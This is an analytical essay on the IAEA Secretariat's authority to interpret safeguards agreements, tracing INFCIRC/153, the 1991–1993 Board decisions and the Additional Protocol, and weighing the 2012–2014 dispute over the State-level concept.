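# The IAEA Secretariat's power to interpret safeguards and the dispute over the State-level concept

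## The agency, its agreements and who decides what they mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It carries out these checks, called safeguards, under agreements with individual states. Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other member states accused the agency's staff, the Secretariat, of widening inspectors' discretion through a "State-level concept" that the members had never approved. The concept is the general idea of planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities as a whole. The IAEA (2014) replied that it was developing the concept "within the existing legal framework".

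That defence is hard to judge without knowing what the framework consists of and who may decide what it means. The agency's founding documents settle less about who may decide than one might expect.

### The Board, the General Conference and the Secretariat

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, has been in force since 1957 and is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Statute gives most authority to the 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the yearly General Conference of all member states elects the other 22 by region. The Board appoints the Director General, approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken one.

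Article VI of the Statute gives each governor one vote and requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting to set the amount of the budget. Other questions need a simple majority, though the Board can decide, also by simple majority, to require two-thirds for further kinds of question. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds for a few more, including the appointment of the Director General and the reopening of a proposal within four months of a vote on it. Safeguards are not among them, so a finding that a state has violated its agreement, or a resolution endorsing one reading of such agreements, needs only a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, and a tie defeats the proposal. If all 35 governors attend and 12 abstain, a proposal passes with 12 votes in favour and 11 against.

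Governors have traditionally preferred consensus to voting. They negotiate until nobody objects, which often produces texts that commit nobody to much. This custom is under strain. In *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (2024), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, described "fractious divisions" in the Board over Iran, Syria, North Korea and naval nuclear propulsion, among other matters.

The General Conference has a wider membership than the Board and weaker powers. It approves the budget and the choice of Director General. It can also discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, make recommendations to the Board or the members, and request reports from the Board. Beyond the powers listed in the Statute, it decides only matters that the Board has referred to it. Its yearly resolutions on safeguards carry political weight, but on a plain reading of the Statute they are recommendations.

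The Secretariat's head, the Director General, is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board makes the finding. No article of the Statute gives the Secretariat authority to interpret safeguards agreements. It interprets them anyway because it has to in order to apply them, and it employs lawyers in Vienna to do this. One of them was Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's Office of Legal Affairs from 1985 to 2013 and became the best-known defender of its interpretation. The biographical note in her paper *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) lists the interpretation of safeguards among her duties there.

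The Board's rules of procedure add to the Secretariat's influence. The Director General draws up the provisional agenda in consultation with the Board's chairman, and the Secretariat prepares the papers the Board asks for and writes the summary records. The Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. The Director General has no vote, but governors often vote on documents that the Director General's staff drafted.

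### Three kinds of agreement and a protocol

Most states deal with the agency under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude one. In April 1971 the Board approved the model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Most of its paragraphs open with the words "The Agreement should provide" because it is a template. The cover of the IAEA's printed edition carries the Board's request that the Director General use the text as the basis for negotiations. Each state is bound by its own agreement, but Rockwood describes all comprehensive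 agreements as identical in substance. If that is right, an interpretation of a paragraph in one state's agreement is difficult to confine to that state.

An item-specific agreement applies only to the material, equipment and facilities that it lists. Countries usually sign one because a supplier country made safeguards a condition of sale. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT, have such agreements.

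The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no duty to accept safeguards. Each has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists civilian facilities and the agency selects some of them to inspect. One purpose of these agreements, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, was to calm fears that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Russia, the leading critic of the State-level concept, therefore has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. The five were among the 190 states where the agency applied safeguards in 2024, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* in Nuclear Engineering International.

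A state may add an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model, to any of these agreements. The protocol gives the agency more information and wider access, and it prevails where the two conflict. A state with a comprehensive agreement that signs a protocol must accept every measure in the model, while states with other types of agreement can choose which measures to accept.

A state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything the state had to declare. Inspectors can test correctness by weighing and measuring what is on the list, but to test completeness they have to look for things that are not on it. In 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement. The most fundamental legal question in the dispute then became whether such agreements had always given the agency the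 job of checking completeness.

A third term is the significant quantity. Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect, in good time, any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. The working definition is the approximate amount with which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Noah Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020), warns against confusing these figures with critical masses, because they allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

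### Applying, interpreting and amending

The model agreement, INFCIRC/153, contains the phrase but neither of the figures in kilograms, which the agency supplied. Few people would call that a change to the agreement, yet the figures determine how hard inspectors look. This is a fair example of how implementation, choosing the means to carry out a rule, overlaps with interpretation, choosing what the rule means.

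Under paragraph 23 of the model agreement, any amendment to a safeguards agreement needs the consent of both the state and the agency. To change all of these agreements, the agency would need the signature of each state in turn, and any state could refuse. An amendment to the Statute, by contrast, binds all members once the General Conference approves it by a two-thirds vote and two-thirds of all members accept it.

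Other steps alter nobody's rights. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) opens with a disclaimer that its descriptions "have no legal status" and do not add to or amend anyone's obligations. Mayhew places the State-level concept in this category. In his view, a change in legal authority, such as the Additional Protocol, requires Board approval, but a technical evolution in how the agency implements safeguards does not. The critics complained, in effect, that the Secretariat had wrongly classed the concept as a technical change.

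Some changes have gone through an intermediate procedure. Each comprehensive agreement comes with subsidiary arrangements that spell out how its procedures work in practice. Code 3.1 of these arrangements used to require a state to send preliminary design information on a new facility 180 days before nuclear material entered it. In 1992 the Board approved a Secretariat proposal to require the information as soon as the state decides to build. The agency then exchanged letters with the states concerned, which agreed to the change without amending the agreements themselves. The State-level concept did not go through a comparable procedure, and whether it needed to depends on whether it changed what states had to do.

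The standard rule for interpreting treaties is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and "subsequent practice", the way the parties have applied the treaty since. The 1969 convention covers only treaties between states, and a safeguards agreement has an international organization as a party. A 1986 convention repeats the rule for such treaties. It has not entered into force, but lawyers generally treat the rule as customary law that applies anyway.

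Practice counts under Article 31 only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Ten years of inspecting in a new way prove little about the law if the inspected state protested throughout. The case is stronger if the state cooperated without comment, though silence is ambiguous. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, concluded in 2018 that silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction.

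Both sides in the safeguards dispute can appeal to past practice, but they cite different periods. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a post on a legal blog, calls Rockwood's position revisionist and contrary to an understanding that IAEA officials and states shared for the first twenty years of comprehensive agreements, when inspectors worked almost entirely on declared material. Rockwood agrees about what inspectors did in those years but regards it as a practical habit with no legal significance. She relies instead on decisions that the Board and the General Conference took from 1991 to 1993. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) objects to using the Board's record this way, arguing that the debates show no subsequent agreement on interpretation because some governors stated their disagreement at the time. This objection has some force,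 because the Board can speak for the agency as one party to an agreement, but the other party is a single state, which may have dissented on the Board or had no seat there.

The "existing legal framework" may also include practice. An IAEA booklet (2013) on the legal basis of safeguards lists "decisions and practices" among the framework's elements, alongside the Statute and the agreements. If so, the framework grows as practice does, and a promise to stay within it restrains the Secretariat less than it first appears to.

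### What a state can do if it disagrees

If a government believes that inspectors are asking for more than its agreement allows, it can call for consultations under paragraph 20 of INFCIRC/153, which gives both sides that right on any question of interpretation or application. Under paragraph 21, the state can also ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite it to the discussion. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) report in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* that when states negotiated paragraph 21, its most important feature was that it let states without a Board seat take part.

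If negotiation fails, either the state or the agency can request arbitration under paragraph 22. Each names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chairman. If any of the three is not chosen within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A ruling needs the agreement of two arbitrators and binds both sides.

Paragraph 22 makes one large exception to arbitration, for the Board's findings under paragraph 19 and the measures that follow from them. Under paragraph 19 the Board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material, even without finding that the state diverted any. The exception came from the Secretariat's own draft, according to Fisher and Mayhew, and the member states accepted it so that arbitrators would not limit the agency's power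 to judge non-compliance. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call for that action without delay, even during a dispute procedure. It seems that a majority of the Board could therefore demand access that a state considers unlawful, treat the refusal as a reason why the agency cannot verify, and so put the dispute outside the arbitrators' authority.

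Neither the IAEA nor any state has ever invoked the arbitration clause of a safeguards agreement. Fisher and Mayhew count six countries that the agency has reported to the Security Council (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), and all six cases fell under the exception. In other disputes, they think the deterrent to arbitration is political. If the agency lost a case, its credibility would suffer and other states might bring cases of little merit. They can imagine arbitration over, say, a state's prolonged obstruction of inspectors, but only after quiet diplomacy had failed.

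A complaint about how the Secretariat plans its inspections would fall outside the exception, so a state with a comprehensive agreement could have taken the State-level concept to arbitration. The ruling would have bound only that state and the agency. Russia was in an even weaker position, because it could bring a dispute only under its own voluntary offer agreement.

The Statute has its own clause, Article XVII, which sends disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice unless the parties choose another method. The article also allows the Board or the General Conference, if the UN General Assembly authorizes it, to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question within the scope of the agency's activities. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it would be the closest thing to a general answer about what comprehensive agreements permit. Under the ordinary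 voting rules, a simple majority in either body could ask for one, but neither body did so during the dispute of 2012 to 2014. With no question before the tribunal or the Court, the Secretariat's working interpretation stands until the Board objects, so it matters a good deal how one can tell whether the Board has objected or agreed.

### Approving, taking note and summing up

Nobody disputes that the Board approved INFCIRC/153 in 1971 and the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Often, though, the Director General submits a report and the Board "takes note" of it, and whether that counts as approval is less obvious.

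Even people sympathetic to the Secretariat disagree about what "taking note" means. Mayhew explains that in IAEA usage it usually means the Board has approved the document. Rockwood calls it a neutral term, an acknowledgment that the Board has received information. UN usage supports Rockwood's reading. *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, which the UN General Assembly adopted as a formal decision in September 2001, defines both expressions as neutral, "neither approval nor disapproval". But the decision concerns the Assembly's own vocabulary, and the IAEA is a separate organization whose Board can mean something else by the same words.

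The Board's record suggests that "taking note" has sometimes accompanied something closer to approval. In March 2002 the Secretariat presented a framework for "integrated safeguards", a leaner mix of inspections for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol where the agency had found nothing amiss. Mayhew recounts that the Board took note of the framework and of the fact that the Director General would put it into practice, and asked him to proceed further as more protocols entered into force. That request did more than acknowledge receipt. The agency's own background page on the meeting refers to the Board's "approval", and Rockwood cites that page by title in the same endnote where she calls the phrase "took note" neutral.

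Mayhew's version fits how the Board and the Secretariat behave. The Secretariat announces a plan, the Board notes it, and work begins. His version is less convincing as an account of what governments have agreed to in law, because Article 31 requires agreement, and a governor with doubts about a report can let the Board take note of it precisely because the words seem to commit no one. Rockwood's version also creates a difficulty for her own side. In September 2013 the Board was asked only to take note of the Director General's first report on the State-level concept. If noting is neutral, the critics were right that the Board had not approved the concept. Rockwood can concede this because she derives the agency's authority from the agreements themselves, which would make fresh approval unnecessary.

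The other ambiguous form is the chairman's summary. At the end of a debate the chairman states what the Board has concluded, and if no governor objects, the statement stands. The Board's voting rules don't cover this practice, and at the 2013 General Conference a few states denied that accepting such a summary is a formal decision. Rockwood calls their argument disingenuous, and on this narrow point she has the stronger case, because their view would leave two earlier Board actions without a basis. The Board used a chairman's summary for its second finding of non-compliance against Iraq, in September 1991, and again in June 1992 when it had Romania's past violations reported to the Security Council.

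In February 1992 the Board, again through a chairman's summary, reaffirmed what Rockwood describes as the agency's right under comprehensive agreements to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use is under safeguards. In a statement quoted by Arms Control Law, Brazil later told the Board that a paper's account of that February was misleading. Brazil said the Board had required assurance about correctness and completeness only for the initial inventories of two particular countries, "not as a general principle", and that Brazil had recorded reservations both times.

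## From checking declarations to looking for undeclared material, 1971 to 1997

Brazil maintained that the Board only dealt with particular cases in February 1992 and did not state a general principle. Whether Brazil was right depends partly on what the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, already required. Paragraph 2 gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied". The safeguards must follow the agreement's terms and cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. (Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.) Their exclusive purpose is to verify that the state does not divert this material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

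The dispute over completeness is largely about the meaning of this sentence. The agency's defenders stress the word "all". They argue that if the agency must ensure that safeguards cover all the material, it should not check only what a state chose to declare. Critics stress the reference to the terms of the agreement, because nearly all of those terms deal with material that the state has reported.

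### Drafting the model agreement

A committee of the Board, open to every member state, negotiated the text between June 1970 and March 1971. Much of what people now cite about those meetings comes from a 1984 review by International Energy Associates, a consulting firm, for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the review was confidential until the US agency released it in 1996. Most governments that argued about paragraph 2 in the early 1990s therefore could not have read it.

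Rockwood's best drafting evidence comes from this review. South Africa's delegation proposed that safeguards and inspection should concern "solely" the material a state had reported, and the committee rejected the proposal. If the committee had accepted it, the critics' reading would be the plain meaning of the agreement, so the rejection makes it hard to argue that paragraph 2 covers only reported material. The rejection shows less about what inspectors may do to find unreported material, because the committee could reject the limit without agreeing on any particular way of searching.

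In *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on his blog Arms Control Law, the American law professor Dan Joyner doubts the review because it records very little of what states other than the United States thought about the question. That is a fair complaint about a history that a US government agency paid for. It affects how much one can infer about the committee's shared understanding, but it doesn't change the fact that the proposal was rejected.

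The same review, *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* by the safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson, helps explain why the agreement seems to have two aims. It traces the second aim, in paragraph 28, to an early draft about measuring "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured there. The committee broadened this to the timely detection of diversion, because seals and cameras, like accounting, might reveal a diversion. The agency's later standard text for signature labelled paragraph 28 the objective of the inspection procedures. Bytchkov and Carlson conclude that paragraph 2 states the agreement's purpose, while paragraph 28 sets a narrower technical target. In practice, the agency worked to the paragraph 28 target for two decades.

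The negotiators struck a separate bargain over inspectors' access. David Fischer describes it in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the agency's official history, which both sides quote. In a passage that Arms Control Law reproduces, he says the delegations of Euratom, the western European nuclear community, obtained a limit on routine inspectors, who would normally go only to "strategic points", places in declared plants that the state and the agency had agreed beforehand. In exchange, the delegations accepted that this limit would not apply to a special inspection if the Board considered one necessary and the state agreed, or if the Board decided that one was urgent and essential.

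### Two decades of auditing

Inspectors under the new agreements worked much like auditors. They divided each plant into "material balance areas", where they could track what came in, what went out and what should be left. About once a year the operator took a physical inventory, and the inspectors compared it with the plant's records and made their own measurements. At every plant, the target was to be able to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into a form usable in a weapon.

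Inspectors did not look for nuclear material that a state had failed to declare, with one exception that Mayhew mentions. They checked research reactors for undeclared irradiation, a way of making plutonium. The Secretariat's yearly conclusions had the same scope. For 1990, the Secretariat found it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for. This conclusion gave no assurance about anything outside safeguards.

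Why inspectors worked this way matters to the legal argument. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2010) blames both the text and the habits that grew up around it. The text kept routine inspectors at strategic points, exempted uranium from most procedures until it was pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, and gave the agency no information about equipment. But the agency also rarely used some of the powers it had. It seldom rechecked a plant's design after the plant opened, and it never went through published information systematically, though it could have. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect a tacit assumption that if a state cheated, another government's intelligence service would notice and tell the agency where to look.

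The special inspection was the main power that the agency had left largely unused. Paragraph 73 lets the agency request one when it considers that its information is "not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities". Officials came to regard the procedure as confrontational and to think it should be tried only with a compelling case. Mayhew counts three formal uses before 1992, all at declared locations, while Rosenthal and colleagues count only one before 1993, which Romania had requested. On either count, the agency had never used a special inspection to enter an undeclared site over a government's objections.

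### What Iraq had hidden

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave IAEA inspectors much wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement does. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre. In buildings there that inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and operated electromagnetic equipment for enriching uranium. Larger plants, some unfinished, stood at undeclared sites around the country. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993.

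Only some of this broke Iraq's safeguards agreement. Iraq should have declared its enriched uranium and plutonium. But it did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate it had produced at Al Qaim, because the material was not yet pure enough. Nor did it have to report the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material. The 180-day rule, still in force then, also allowed it not to declare several large plants under construction.

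Safeguards in Iraq therefore had two gaps. Inspectors were not looking for things that Iraq should have declared, and the agreement did not require Iraq to declare much of what would have revealed the programme. Bolder use of paragraph 2 might have closed the first gap, but only new obligations on states could close the second. People arguing about completeness often treat the two gaps as one.

Governments also failed. Some had been tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme in the year before the war, and at least one suspected the site at Tarmiya. None gave the agency usable evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough to justify a special inspection, since the agency would have needed much stronger evidence.

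### Four decisions, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement that September. It had run enrichment plants outside safeguards for years, so there was obvious reason to doubt its first list of nuclear material. In the same month, the Board and the General Conference each adopted a resolution asking the Director General, Hans Blix, to verify the "correctness and completeness" of the country's inventory. African governments had drafted both resolutions, so this first case does not fit very well with Joyner's description of the Board in these years as following the lead of the United States. Twenty years earlier, South Africa had itself tried to restrict inspectors to reported material.

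The investigation went well, largely because South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They asked about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and about an abandoned nuclear test facility near the Pelindaba research centre. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. The case is a weak precedent for the agency's legal powers, since South Africa consented to everything, but it showed that inspectors with wide access could reach a reasonable judgement about completeness.

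The Board made its more general statement on 25 February 1992, in response to a Secretariat paper on special inspections. In a chairman's summary, it reaffirmed that the agency could undertake such inspections "when necessary and appropriate" and could ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. It also reaffirmed the agency's right to additional information and locations, in accordance with the Statute and all comprehensive agreements. It expected special inspections only on rare occasions. The Secretariat had also wanted the Board to endorse the use of information from governments' intelligence services, but the summary omitted this, and Germany and Belgium later expressed disappointment. Pakistan reminded the Board that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any changes would have to be agreed with each state individually.

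The wording was general, as Rockwood says, and covered all comprehensive agreements, not just two countries. But it gave inspectors no new means of access. The Board most clearly reaffirmed the right to use a procedure that was already in the text, and it expected that procedure to be used rarely.

The Romanian case of June 1992 was simpler. A new government told the agency that the previous regime had broken the country's safeguards agreement. The Board, again through a chairman's summary, had Blix report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes". The case confirmed that a state can be in breach over things it hid in the past, but it is weak evidence about the agency's power to search, because the Romanians volunteered the information.

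North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and its first declaration included a reactor and a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The government said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single batch, from damaged fuel. The agency's analysis of plutonium samples and of dust from the plant's equipment indicated several batches. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two disguised structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste. Any waste there might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military, and then rejected Blix's request for a special inspection.

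In late February 1993 the Board adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling it essential to "verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of North Korea's initial report. The resolution also declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent", using the wording of paragraph 18. The Board had never before used that paragraph to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

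The decision on North Korea carries the most legal weight of the four. The Board asserted the power to verify completeness against a state that denied it, under a comprehensive agreement alone and years before any additional protocol existed. Still, like the South African decision, it concerned a state's initial report, which the agreement already allows inspectors to verify through ad hoc inspections. A government could support both decisions without accepting that inspectors should test completeness every year in every state, and this was roughly Brazil's position. Rockwood replies that a right under identical agreements cannot exist in only two countries. That seems correct about the meaning of paragraph 2, but it does not establish what each governor thought the Board was deciding.

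### Programme 93+2 and the new protocol

By 1993 nearly everyone in Vienna agreed that safeguards needed strengthening, but they agreed less on how far the agency could go without asking states for new powers. In February the Secretariat suggested that it could borrow various measures from the new Chemical Weapons Convention and apply them under existing agreements. In April an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed more ambitious steps, such as sampling air, water and surfaces for traces of nuclear work. At the Board's meeting in June, Germany said that existing agreements probably did not cover most of the proposals. It worried that the agency would come to look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl".

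Blix's staff then set up a programme to study costs, techniques and legal questions, with proposals due in early 1995, hence the name Programme 93+2. The second volume of the Brookhaven study, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), covers the legal questions. From the start, the Secretariat accepted that any measure beyond the agreements would need the consent of the states concerned. In November 1994 it added that INFCIRC/153 left many details of implementation to the agency, so many of the new measures might fall within existing authority.

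In February 1995 the Secretariat set out two ways of reading the agreements. Under the first, the agency had an obligation to verify both that declared material was not diverted and that no undeclared material existed, and the agreements should be interpreted to enable it to do so. Under the second, the agency might well have such obligations, but it needed explicit authority for any specific measure. The two readings differed over whether an obligation to verify implied the powers needed to carry it out.

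When governments stated their positions in March, Egypt preferred the restrictive approach. France, speaking for the European Union, and Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, wanted additional legal authority for measures beyond the existing arrangements. Spain disagreed and suggested that the Board or the General Conference might simply adopt an interpretative declaration.

That would have easily given the Secretariat a good deal of power, but the Secretariat argued against it. It told the Board that it "should not read more authority into agreements than was clearly implied". The Board was free to read its own Statute and INFCIRC/153 liberally, but each actual agreement was with a state, and the agency could not interpret it alone. Voluntary cooperation was welcome but unstable, because a state could withdraw it. The agency would therefore need a further legal instrument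 with each state. Joyner would make a similar argument against the same institution nearly twenty years later.

In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures that it thought it could apply under existing agreements, and Part 2 contained those for which it wanted new authority. Environmental sampling fell under both parts, depending on where inspectors took the samples. Part 1 covered any place they already had a right to enter, but they needed Part 2 to take samples anywhere else.

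The Secretariat made this distinction itself, and the Board went along with it. In June 1995 the Board "took note" of the plan to begin Part 1. Fischer later wrote that the Board had authorized these measures, and Mayhew wrote that it had approved them, which again shows how much people read into "took note".

For Part 2, the Secretariat first proposed letting each state choose its own legal form, such as a protocol or an exchange of letters, according to how that state understood the agency's existing powers. The United States liked this because it avoided a debate on the exact limits of those powers. The European Union wanted identical terms for everyone, and the idea of a single instrument won. The Secretariat submitted a draft in May 1996, and a new committee open to all members negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol without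 change on 15 May 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of certain sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can ask for access to other places. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, states without nuclear weapons agreed to all this only because the five nuclear-weapon states promised to accept some of the measures too. The United States accepted all the measures, while Russia and China accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

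After the May 1996 draft, neither the Board nor the committee returned to the question of how much authority the agency already had, and it remained unanswered. Rosenthal and colleagues think both the Secretariat and the governments preferred to assume that the agency needed new authority, because they would otherwise face a long and perhaps inconclusive quarrel over which measures required it. Avoiding that quarrel let them finish the protocol in under a year.

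### Why have a protocol if the power already existed?

Joyner raised that question in 2013, in Arms Control Law's *The New IAEA State Level Safeguards Approach Report*. He wrote that, by the agency's own account, it had always had full authority to verify completeness, chose not to use it for decades, and realized after Iraq that it had to. On this account, the agency then created a new treaty and asked every state to sign it, so that it could exercise a power it already had. Joyner finds this absurd and calls it revisionist. He thinks the agency's lawyers wanted to persuade states that had not signed the protocol that they were under much the same scrutiny as states that had.

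Rockwood answers that the comprehensive agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to verify completeness, but only limited tools for doing so, such as special inspections. The protocol adds routine and predictable access and information, so that inspectors can detect signs of hidden work earlier.

Her answer settles the question as Joyner asked it. No reading of paragraph 2 would oblige a state to report a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, so the agency needed a new instrument to require such reports, whether or not it already had a duty to check that declarations were complete. A tax office may likewise have a duty to assess all of a person's income and still need a new law before it can see bank records. The protocol's existence therefore doesn't prove that the agency lacked the earlier duty.

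Joyner's 2014 argument, published on Arms Control Law, is better because it concerns the structure of the agreement. He reads paragraph 2 in its context, as the Vienna Convention requires. That context is a long set of procedures for checking what a state has declared, with special inspections as the only route to anything else. He argues that it would make no sense for the drafters to grant a broad authority and then supply procedures for half of it. In his view, the authority and the tools are the same thing, so paragraph 2 extends only as far as the procedures do.

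Valeri Bytchkov explains this by the structure of INFCIRC/153. Part I sets out the general obligations, including paragraph 2, and Part II contains the procedures. In an interview with Mayhew, Bytchkov said that Part I provides what the agency needs to look at a state as a whole, while Part II rests on a plant-by-plant method that the drafters inherited from the older, item-specific system. Bytchkov and Carlson call this a "mechanistic transfer" of procedures suited to a fixed list of safeguarded items into an agreement covering everything a state possesses. In Bytchkov's view, the agency's right to ensure completeness lay dormant until the case of Iraq.

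This explanation is convincing as history, and it removes the supposed absurdity. Committees working under pressure often write broad aims and then borrow the procedures they already have. But it only partly supports Rockwood's legal argument. A state that signed the agreement consented to both parts, and it can fairly say that it accepted the broad duty in Part I because Part II kept the burden predictable. Bytchkov himself told Mayhew that the mismatch was why an additional instrument became necessary.

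### Where the two sides agree

In an earlier exchange reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards*, Joyner wrote that Iran's comprehensive agreement let the agency assess whether a declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. By September 2014 he accepted that the agency could pursue any question about undeclared material through a special inspection. He thereby conceded that the agreement gives the agency some power to assess completeness, and the argument shifted to how the agency may use that power.

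He also attributes to Rockwood a claim that she does not make in the article he was answering, that inspectors may demand access anywhere in a country, as often as they like and under no set procedure. If that were so, the protocol would reduce the agency's powers, because it puts conditions on access. But Rockwood names special inspections as the tool available under the older agreements and calls such tools limited. If she is right about that, a state without a protocol can still refuse a visit to an undeclared site unless the agency follows the special inspection procedure.

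The remaining dispute is whether the agency may look for signs of undeclared material or only follow up signs that reach it. Rockwood dismisses the second view, citing a joke that Blix made in 1995 about a person who searches for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there. Paragraph 73 gives her a stronger argument. It requires the agency to judge whether its information is adequate, which the agency can't do without comparing a state's declaration with whatever else it knows. Reading scientific journals or studying satellite photographs in Vienna also requires nothing of the state. This part of her case holds without relying on what the Board did later.

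Even so, the distinction between right and tools disadvantages some states. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only where a protocol is in force. For other states it reports only on declared material, because it lacks the means to say more. This practice is honest about the limits of the evidence, but it also means that a state which declines a voluntary protocol can never receive the broader finding, however well it behaves. Joyner's complaint about pressure on such states seems stronger than his reading of paragraph 2.

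### What officials believed before 1991

The charge of revisionism rests on how agency officials used to describe the agency's job. Joyner quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency's legal office from 1984 to 1993 and later became Director General. In a 2011 book, ElBaradei wrote that for decades the world expected the agency only to verify what NPT members had declared. But he also wrote there that the agency could "theoretically" have used special inspections to look for undeclared material, and that it had almost never done so. Both sides can cite him, because the first remark describes what people expected of the agency and the second describes a power it held.

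The meaning of Fischer's history is also disputed. Joyner relies on passages in which Fischer calls the 1971 system largely one of "auditing the State's nuclear material accounts" and writes that the protocol will supply legal authority for measures beyond that system. In a comment on the 2013 Arms Control Law post, a reader signing as Marianne replied that Fischer meant the opposite. She pointed to a parenthesis in the passage Joyner quoted, where Fischer notes that the agreement required states to notify all material in peaceful uses. Joyner replaced the parenthesis with an ellipsis when quoting the passage again in 2014.

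Marianne added other passages, including Fischer's statement that the standard agreement permits special inspections wherever the agency has reason to believe undeclared material may exist, and that the Board had "formally reaffirmed" this right. She argued that the Board could only reaffirm a right that already existed, though a Board that wants a new power has good reason to describe it as an existing one. Together, the passages support Joyner on what inspectors did and on the need for new authority to take new measures. They also support Rockwood on the state's duty to declare everything and on the agency's right to pursue what a state left out.

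Joyner also cites the Brookhaven study in support of his view. He quotes its conclusion that the existence of the protocol suggests, "politically, if not also legally", that the agency cannot apply the protocol's measures in states that have not signed one. But Rockwood does not say that it can. On the point in dispute, Rosenthal and colleagues contradict Joyner in the study's first volume, where they write that the basic undertakings of INFCIRC/153 cover both correctness and completeness. Joyner mentions that he had not read the whole study.

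### How much the Board's later decisions add

The text and the drafting record show that a state must declare all its material and that the agency may pursue doubts about whether it has. Rockwood needs the decisions of 1991 to 1993 to show that the agency must also seek assurance about undeclared material continually, in every state, as part of its ordinary work. How far those decisions support the argument depends on how much weight later practice carries in interpreting the text.

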